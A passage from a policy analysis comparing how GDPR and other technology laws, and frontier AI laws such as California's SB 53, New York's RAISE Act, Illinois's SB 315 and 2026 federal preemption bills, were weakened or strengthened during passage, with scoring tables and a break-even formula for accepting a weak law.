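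| Parliament, 2014 | 5% or €100 million | Explicit | "Without undue delay" | Public bodies, firms with data on over 5,000 people a year, firms whose core work is monitoring or sensitive data |
| Council, 2015 | 2% or €1 million | Unambiguous, but explicit for sensitive data | 72 hours, only if the risk is high | Nobody, unless another law requires it |
| Final, 2016 | 4% or €20 million | Unambiguous, but explicit for sensitive data | 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | Public bodies, firms whose core work is large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |

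The maximum fine fell, rose, fell and rose again before adoption. For the largest companies, the final ceiling is 80 percent of Parliament's and double the Commission's. The ceiling changed differently for smaller companies because the fixed amounts applied to them. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, it was €2 million in the Commission's proposal, €100 million in Parliament's text and €20 million in the final law, which is 20 percent of Parliament's figure and ten times the Commission's.

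The 4 percent maximum applies to unlawful processing, including processing without valid consent, but not to every violation. Failing to report a breach or appoint a data protection officer carries a maximum fine of 2 percent or €10 million. For a large company, the ceiling for those two violations is the same 2 percent the Commission proposed in 2012.

The Council mostly won on consent. Changing "explicit" to "unambiguous" weakened the text less than it appears to, because the Commission's definition and the final one both require a statement or a clear affirmative action. A pre-ticked box fails under either. Parliament's rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it also survived. The Commission's ban on relying on consent where one side has much more power than the other shrank to a passage in the recitals.

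This provision is easy to miscode. The Council's comparison crosses out deleted words, but the strikethrough can disappear when software copies the text. "Explicit" then appears to remain in the Council's definition, and a program comparing the copied texts would miss the deletion. The clean text that the Council circulated on 11 June 2015 doesn't contain the word.

GDPR's deadline for reporting a data breach rose from 24 hours to 72 before adoption. The Council also wanted to require reports only for high-risk breaches, but the final law requires one unless the breach is unlikely to create any risk. A company that loses customer records therefore has to report the loss even if no thief has used them yet. GDPR's negotiators kept the kind of early warning that SB 53 lost for stolen model weights.

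The final GDPR made data protection officers mandatory again for some organisations, after the Council had made them optional. It covers fewer firms than the Commission's rule, but it is probably better targeted. A steel company with 300 staff no longer needs an officer, while a health app with 20 staff and a million users does. Parliament's rule would have covered a small shop with 6,000 people on its mailing list, so removing that test seems to have improved the law more than weakened it.

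Parliament restored the clause on foreign access to data in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The final law has a weaker version, which leaves companies other legal routes for sending data abroad.

### Lobby papers and amendments

In February 2013 a website called LobbyPlag began comparing companies' position papers with the amendments members of Parliament had proposed. It grew out of work by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had noticed similarities between the two. LobbyPlag searched for identical passages. Techdirt's *How Lobbyists' Changes To EU Data Protection Regulation Were Copied Word-For-Word* (2013) explains that the site also matched deletions, because some members had proposed removing exactly the words companies wanted removed.

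The Daily Dot reported 64 cases of identical text, including passages from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* lists three British members with lobby content in between 22.73 and 25.45 percent of their amendments. These percentages look more exact than they are. The highest is consistent with 14 amendments out of 55, in which case one more or less would change it by almost two percentage points.

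Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013), saw the copying as evidence that companies were helping to strip out protections. Rivals replied that members who favoured privacy had also copied suggestions, according to The Independent. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green member, answered that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and campaigners far fewer. Marco Maas, who set up the site, blamed the copying on members' workload, and said one German member had told him he had no idea where his own wording came from.

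Copied wording shows where an amendment came from, but most of these amendments did not advance. Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* notes that the first comparison covered the internal market committee. That committee only advised the civil liberties committee, which led on the file. Fines are a good test because the request is easy to trace. The Chamber of Commerce asked for lower fines than the 2 percent the Commission had proposed. Parliament voted for higher ones, the Council kept the 2 percent, and the final law doubled it.

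Text matching also misses a lobbyist's idea once a legislator has rewritten it. Hildén (2021), in *Lobby In/Policy Out?*, avoided this problem by comparing concepts as well as wording in successive versions of GDPR and in position papers. He found that interest representatives had introduced key concepts in the final law. This is better evidence of influence than copied sentences in failed amendments, though it doesn't show that the influence weakened the law. "Pseudonymous" data, which nobody can tie to a person without extra information kept elsewhere, shows how hard that is to judge. The Commission's proposal didn't define it, and Parliament and the Council both added definitions. The concept can encourage companies to store data more safely, but it can also give them an argument for lighter duties.

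*Shifting battlegrounds*, a University of Amsterdam study, applied a structural topic model to every lobby document from two GDPR consultations, which the researchers had obtained through a freedom of information request. The model groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document deals with each topic. This method can identify what companies argued about, but a researcher would still have to compare the arguments with the legal texts, as Hildén did, to find out whether they worked.

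For AI laws, the most useful study would combine these methods by listing every request in the lobby papers before reading the final law, then recording which ones each draft adopted. An analyst who reads the final law first will notice the requests that succeeded and overlook the rest.

### Four other technology laws

GDPR could be an exception, so the comparison needs laws that ended differently.

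The **Digital Markets Act (EU, 2022)**, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and users, became stronger after the Commission proposed it in December 2020. The maximum fine stayed at 10 percent of turnover but rose to 20 percent for repeat offenders, and Parliament added a duty to let messaging services connect with one another. The main weakening was that the size threshold rose from €6.5 billion to €7.5 billion of European turnover. Five of the first six companies that the Commission named as gatekeepers were American, so European governments had few national champions to protect. In the AI Act negotiations, by contrast, France and Germany had Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

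**ePrivacy Regulation (EU, withdrawn).** The Commission proposed new rules on online tracking and confidential communications in January 2017. The Council took four years to agree on a position, and talks with Parliament then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. An older directive remains in force, and another EU law has since extended that directive's confidentiality rules to messaging apps, which achieved part of the proposal's aim.

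The May 2021 draft of the UK's **Online Safety Act** (2023) would have made large platforms address content that was legal but harmful to adults. In November 2022, after objections about free speech, many from its own party, the government replaced that duty with a requirement to give users tools to filter such content. The fines of up to 10 percent of turnover and the duties to protect children remained, and the rules on senior managers' criminal liability became stricter.

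**California Consumer Privacy Act (2018).** Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to a public vote. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed its own version by 28 June 2018, and the governor signed one that day. Mactaggart's text let consumers sue over any violation for at least $1,000. The law allowed suits only over data breaches, with damages of $100 to $750. It kept the right to stop companies from selling personal data and added a right to have data deleted. Legislators had a strong reason not to weaken the bill severely, because voters might otherwise have approved a stricter text that would have been hard to amend.

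### From cases to a base rate

One way to quantify how much each law weakened is to score four important provisions from its first official text, or from the ballot proposal in California's case. A provision gets 1 if the enacted law kept or strengthened it, 0.5 if it survived in weaker form and 0 if it disappeared.

| Law | Kept or strengthened | Weakened | Gone | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
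| GDPR | Fine | Consent, breach reports, data protection officers | | 0.63 |
| Digital Markets Act | Fine, ban on combining data without consent, ban on favouring own services | Size threshold | | 0.88 |
| ePrivacy Regulation | | | Fine, consent to tracking, confidentiality of messaging apps, browser privacy settings | 0 |
| Online Safety Act | Fine, protection of children, managers' liability | | "Legal but harmful" duty for adults | 0.75 |
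| California privacy law | Right to know, right to stop sales | Private suits, damages | | 0.75 |
| **All five** | | | | **0.60** |
| **The four that passed** | | | | **0.75** |

The scores come to 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Leaving out the ePrivacy Regulation raises the average to 0.75, which shows how much a study flatters the process if it looks only at laws that passed. The two figures are connected:

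expected share retained = probability that the bill passes × share retained if it passes

The expected share here is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The 0.8 comes from choosing four bills that passed and one that failed, so it doesn't measure how often technology bills pass. If only one bill in ten passed, the expected share for a newly introduced bill would be 0.075.

The same method gives lower scores for AI laws. SB 53's baseline is the July 2025 text. The baseline for the EU's foundation-model rules is Parliament's position, because the Commission's proposal had no such rules.

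| Law | Kept or strengthened | Weakened | Gone | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for foundation models | Copyright | Risk assessment, testing, cybersecurity | | 0.63 |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Audits | 0.50 |
| RAISE Act, from March 2025 | Published safety plans | Incident reports | Release ban, audits | 0.38 |
| SB 1047, vetoed | | | All four main duties | 0 |
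| **All four** | | | | **0.38** |
| **The three that passed** | | | | **0.50** |

By these scores, enacted AI laws kept half of their main provisions, and the other technology laws kept three quarters. Part of the gap arises because two of the three enacted AI laws are measured from their strongest draft, while the other technology laws are mostly measured from their first. If GDPR is measured from Parliament's text, all four of its provisions count as weakened and its score falls from 0.63 to 0.50, the same as the AI average.

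New York's RAISE Act is the only enacted AI law in the table measured from its first version, and it scored lower than all four technology laws that passed. That is some evidence that the act was weakened an unusual amount, but it is only one law. The table omits Illinois's act, which would raise the average for enacted AI laws from 0.50 to 0.63 if it had kept all four main provisions of its first full draft.

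### How far to trust the base rate

Five cases give only a very rough estimate. The technology laws' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the standard error of their average is 0.35 ÷ √5, or about 0.16. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval is wide, running from about 0.2 to the top of the scale. With 40 laws and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about ±0.11. These intervals assume a random sample, but the cases here are famous laws picked because their outcomes varied.

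A better study would take a few legislatures, list every bill that put duties on technology companies, including those that died in committee, and draw the sample from that list. One person would choose the provisions from each bill's first text without reading its final text. The tables above lean toward provisions that people fought over, which makes losses look more common than they were. The method also leaves out additions, such as the Digital Markets Act's messaging rule and SB 53's reports on new models.

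Knowing how a law turned out can also bias coders. Because GDPR has a reputation as the world's strictest privacy law, they may be tempted to code the change in consent as a repair, which would raise GDPR's score to 0.75. Less famous laws would be easier to code fairly, because few coders would recognise them.

The most serious limit of this comparison is that these technology laws mostly deal with common harms, such as data breaches and misuse of personal information, so regulators can see whether the rules work. The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 160,000 breach reports in roughly the first 20 months of GDPR. With that many reports, regulators would soon notice a reporting deadline that was too short or too long.

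Mistakes in a frontier AI law would be much harder to find and correct than mistakes in a consumer law that kept the same share of its provisions, because frontier AI laws mainly address disasters that may never happen. Suppose an amendment to each law removes a provision that would have prevented a tenth of the harm. If the consumer law deals with 1,000 harms a year, the amendment adds 100 a year, and regulators could notice within months. If the AI law deals with a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the amendment adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance, or one extra disaster in a thousand years on average, which no regulator could detect from experience.

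## Whether a weak law leads to a stronger one or blocks it

Regulators are unlikely to learn from experience that a frontier AI law is too weak, so whether a diluted law gets stronger depends mostly on politics. Sponsors such as Alex Bores expect a weak law to be a first step, while some critics fear that legislators will then see no need for a stronger one.

A weak law can lead to a stronger one. The agency that runs it learns the subject, and the reports it collects may show where the rules fail. Companies that already comply have less to lose from a slightly stricter version, and auditors who earn money from the law have a reason to defend it. Legislators can also amend an existing statute instead of writing a new one.

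A weak law can also block a stronger one. Legislators may turn to other subjects, and the public may assume that somebody is checking the models when nobody is. Other governments may copy the weak text because it is ready to use and industry has accepted it. A federal law could then bar states from requiring anything more.

### Passing a weak law or waiting

A formula shows how much a weak law must lower the chance of a stronger one before passing it is a mistake. Suppose a strong law is worth 1, no law is worth 0 and the weak law on offer is worth v. The chance of a strong law later is p if the legislature rejects the weak law and q if it passes it.

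Rejecting the weak law is worth p on average. Passing it is worth 1 with probability q and v otherwise, which comes to q + (1 − q)v, or v + q(1 − v). Passing is therefore better when

v + q(1 − v) > p

which is the same as q > (p − v) ÷ (1 − v).

If v is 0.1 and p is 30 percent, the weak law is worth passing when q exceeds about 22 percent, so it can lower the chance of a strong law by almost 8 percentage points. If v is 0.4, the weak law is worth passing at any q, because a certain 0.4 is better than a 30 percent chance of 1.

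| Value of the weak law (v) | Lowest q if p is 30% | Lowest q if p is 50% | Lowest q if p is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 38% | 63% |
| 0.4 | Any | 17% | 50% |

If a weak law is worth more than p, its sponsor doesn't need to show that it will lead to a stronger one. The illustrative estimates for SB 53 put its value at 0.31 to 0.72 of the July 2025 text. If that text counts as the strong law, waiting made sense only if the chance of getting it later was above 31 percent, and perhaps much higher. If the strong law is instead one that lets the state stop a dangerous release, SB 53 is worth a far smaller fraction of it, and q matters much more.

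The formula leaves out timing. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years and a strong law, if it comes, takes three years to arrive. Waiting is then worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the weak law protects people from the start. With v at 0.1, the lowest acceptable q falls from 22 to 17 percent. If passing the weak law also delayed the strong one from year three to year five, the lowest acceptable q would rise to 24 percent.

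The timing of the danger also matters. If most of it comes in the first three years, a strong law would arrive too late either way, so the weak law is better at any q. If most of it comes after a strong law could have passed, early protection adds little and the original 22 percent applies.

### What climate policy suggests

The most developed research on this question is about climate policy. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) use evidence from Germany and California to argue that a modest early policy can lower the barriers to a stricter one. They call this sequencing. An earlier report, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), gives more detail and names four kinds of barrier: cost, opposition from groups that would lose, a lack of expertise or legal power in government, and the fear that other places will do nothing.

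Solar power is the clearest example of a falling cost barrier. In 2000, solar power in Germany needed about €500 per megawatt-hour in support. Guaranteed prices created a protected market in which manufacturers learned to build panels more cheaply, though global markets later drove much of the fall in cost. In the early 2000s, Germany and California aimed to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewables by 2020. By 2010, Germany had raised its 2020 target to 30 percent and California to 33 percent.

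The early policies also created allies and expertise. Green businesses helped defend California's climate law against a ballot initiative in 2010. Decades of regulating air quality helped the state's Air Resources Board set up a market in carbon emissions.

The same research describes what Pahle and colleagues call bad lock-in. German renewable energy companies that had grown on the early subsidies became significant opponents of replacing those subsidies with a stricter carbon price, which shows that supporters of an early policy can come to oppose the next one. Rules that exempted older power plants from emission standards also proved hard to reverse.

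To show that one policy led to another, a researcher has to identify a barrier, explain how the early policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that this is very hard to establish and present their account as hypotheses. They also chose two of the world's most advanced climate jurisdictions, so their cases were likely to be successes. Pahle says in a press release from his institute, PIK in Potsdam, that sequencing is "by no means an automatism".

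A broader study gives some support. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading to carbon pricing. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), adds that the countries adopted carbon pricing late in the sequence. But the working paper covers countries that eventually had a national carbon price, so it can't show how many others took the early steps and stopped there, which an estimate of q requires.

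AI laws probably lower costs less than solar subsidies did, because no AI law makes safety testing cheaper the way mass production made panels cheaper. They could still build expertise and allies. The bigger difference is the time available. California had been regulating air quality since the 1960s when it passed its main climate law in 2006, and few people who worry about AI catastrophes expect to have forty years.

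### From SB 53 to Illinois's audits

Only part of the sequence of SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 is good evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones. SB 1047 was a strong bill that failed, and the weaker SB 53 followed a year later. This suggests that p was low in California at the time, but it is not evidence about q. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the original RAISE Act did not grow out of California's law.

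Illinois is the clearest case of a state building on another state's enacted weak law to pass a stronger one. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, about nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that it is modelled on the California and New York laws and adds mandatory yearly audits by an independent third party.

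Illinois's audits start in 2028, when the duty to publish a safety framework also begins. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must say whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. California's deleted audits would have begun in 2030. Illinois restored them for much the same companies, with a start date two years earlier.

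Illinois comes close to passing the test for sequencing. The barrier was industry opposition. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 315, and in April 2026 its representative told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". Companies could also adapt their compliance programs for the earlier laws, which made a third law cheaper to accept.

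Another explanation is the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) says the model's announcement in April 2026 caused a remarkable shift in the debate, in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned Mythos at the signing. The earlier laws may have made the text acceptable while Mythos made the subject urgent, and nobody can say how far either would have moved the bill alone.

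The audits are also weaker than they sound. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor would only check whether a company follows its own framework, even if following it leaves "a risky thing to have out in the world". Bullock worries that because companies pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble, and Illinois has no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Both objections suggest that the audits add to v, but perhaps not much until somebody writes the standards.

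Newsom's 2026 proposals for a stricter law also fit this pattern, but the year's AI break-outs may explain them just as well.

### New York and Colorado

New York is the best example of a weak law holding back a stronger one. Its legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Without SB 53, she would have had to write her own alternative. She also had a reason to prefer California's approach, since companies would face similar rules in both states.

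Without SB 53, Hochul might still have cut the RAISE Act or vetoed it, since her signing memo's objection to its vague duties did not depend on California. If she would have vetoed it, SB 53 gave New York a law it would not otherwise have had. But if she would have signed something close to the June text, New York lost its strongest provision because of SB 53. In either case, California's text was the upper limit only briefly, because Illinois went beyond it little more than three months after Hochul signed the amendment.

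SB 53 may also give false assurance. Bullock writes that xAI complies with it by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. A reader who knows only that the law requires a framework could think that xAI has the same safeguards as its competitors. But the framework is public, so critics can also use it as evidence that the law needs a minimum standard. It could therefore help block a stronger law or lead to one, depending on whether anyone acts on it.

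Colorado shows a different danger, that a law can be weakened after it is enacted. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions on jobs, housing, health care and insurance. It required developers and large businesses to take reasonable steps against discrimination, assess risks regularly and disclose in detail how they used AI. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) reports that xAI and the US Department of Justice sued over the act, and that the attorney general agreed in April 2026 to suspend enforcement. Meanwhile, a task force that Governor Jared Polis had set up, partly at the request of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, negotiated a replacement, largely in private.

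Legislators introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, late on 1 May, and a committee approved it unanimously four days later. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system is making a major decision about them, and to give more information on request if the decision goes against them. Until 2030, companies have up to 60 days to fix a violation. The Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, who also sponsored the 2024 act, said it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". The bill has since become law.

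Colorado apparently never enforced its 2024 act because it was not due to take effect until June 2026. A long delay before a law takes effect gives opponents time to remove it before it has produced any evidence or gained any allies. New York's nine-month delay and the roughly 18 months before Illinois's first audits carry the same risk, although those laws have more industry support than Colorado's had.

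The break-even formula assumes that the weak law survives. If a law with a v of 0.1 has a 30 percent chance of being repealed, it is worth 0.07 on average, and the lowest acceptable q rises only slightly, from 22 to about 25 percent. Colorado is a bigger problem for people who expect a strong law to last, because its original act was stronger than its later one.

### Estimating q from three states

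If Illinois counts as a step up and New York and Colorado as steps down, there is one success in three cases. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 percent, so the count is almost useless for estimating the success rate. The cases also aren't independent, because the same companies lobbied on several of the bills, and New York and Illinois both borrowed from California.

Three cases can still rule out some general claims. SB 53 did not stop another state from requiring audits, so a weak law doesn't always block a stronger one. Colorado's legislature replaced its own act within two years, so AI laws don't always get stronger over time. A legislator can't use either conclusion to predict what will happen to a particular bill.

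Evidence is missing on how often states pass a strong AI law without first passing a weak one. A better study would compare states that passed a weak law with similar states whose bills failed, and count how many in each group had a strong law five years later. Even that study would be too small to settle close cases, because reliably detecting a difference between 22 and 30 percent would take about 470 states in each group. With 25 in each, it could detect only a large difference, such as 10 against 50 percent. States that pass weak laws are probably more interested in AI to begin with, which would make strong laws look more likely to follow from weak ones than they are.

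Legislators' records may be more informative than statistics. A committee analysis would be direct evidence of blocking if it showed that the committee rejected an audit requirement because California has none, and of building if the committee adopted one because California's framework law makes audits possible.

### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could decide this for every state at once by overriding, or *preempting*, state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). In July they introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

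The June draft is evidence for both mechanisms. It used a weak state law, SB 53, as the starting point for a stronger federal one. Bullock found that it copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word, then added powers that no state has matched. A federal centre with $100 million a year would license auditors, and the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. However, the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance, because it might lock in an inadequate framework from 2026.

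Critics disagreed about how much the June draft would override. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed California's law on publishing summaries of training data among the laws it would override. Bullock thought courts would also strike down Colorado's replacement act and parts of a Texas law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's, which is hard to reconcile with the wording Bullock quotes. It also quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

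Two more proposals followed. Drawing on a Reuters report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate talks, September | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
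| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on catastrophic risk | Some, details unknown | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Unknown | No end date known |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed | Licensed | Still in dispute | Certify themselves |
| Stopping a release | No clear power | Government can halt deployment | Government can block, company can go to court | Only a court can, at Commerce's request |

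The FRONTIER Act narrowed the June draft's override of state laws but made it permanent. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Lori Trahan's office presents the bill as a single national standard for the largest developers, and a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calls it "only the first step". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the power to halt deployment but objects that state laws would lapse immediately, while the federal market for outside checks would take years to set up. It also objects that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of a high-risk model justified releasing it, and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

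The gap in coverage could be long. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and federal audits took three years to begin, no developer would face a compulsory audit until 2030, whereas Illinois's audits would have started in 2028.

Critics were harsher about Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the harm reached the level that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. Evaluators could take payment from the companies they checked, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

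Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the main objections. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, argued that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

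The draft's requirement for court approval can be defended. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Bullock criticised that decision for giving the company no due process, and wanted Congress to replace such improvised orders with a proper framework. Requiring a court's approval would prevent arbitrary orders but slow the response to a real emergency. Hashim also considers the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

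Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on preemption of state powers was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections, but his reply leaves open whether Commerce would get any power to write rules.

The formula shows why that power matters. Suppose the existing state laws are worth 0.2, a strong law is worth 1, and, without a federal law, there is a 50 percent chance that a state or Congress will pass a strong law later. Passing no federal law is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If preemption leaves only Congress able to act and the chance drops to 20 percent, the federal law has to be worth at least 0.5 to match that, two and a half times the value of the state laws it replaces. If an agency could tighten the rules without a new vote, raising the chance to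 40 percent, a federal law worth 0.33 would be enough.

Congress can also keep q high by letting states seek waivers to set stricter rules. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but California can ask for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states can then adopt. Pahle and colleagues credit this process with repeatedly raising federal standards. None of the 2026 AI bills appears to contain such a waiver.

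None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor, and the House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. The senators had not published any text by mid-September, and no revised version of Anthropic's draft seems to be public. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them when California may be considering stricter rules.
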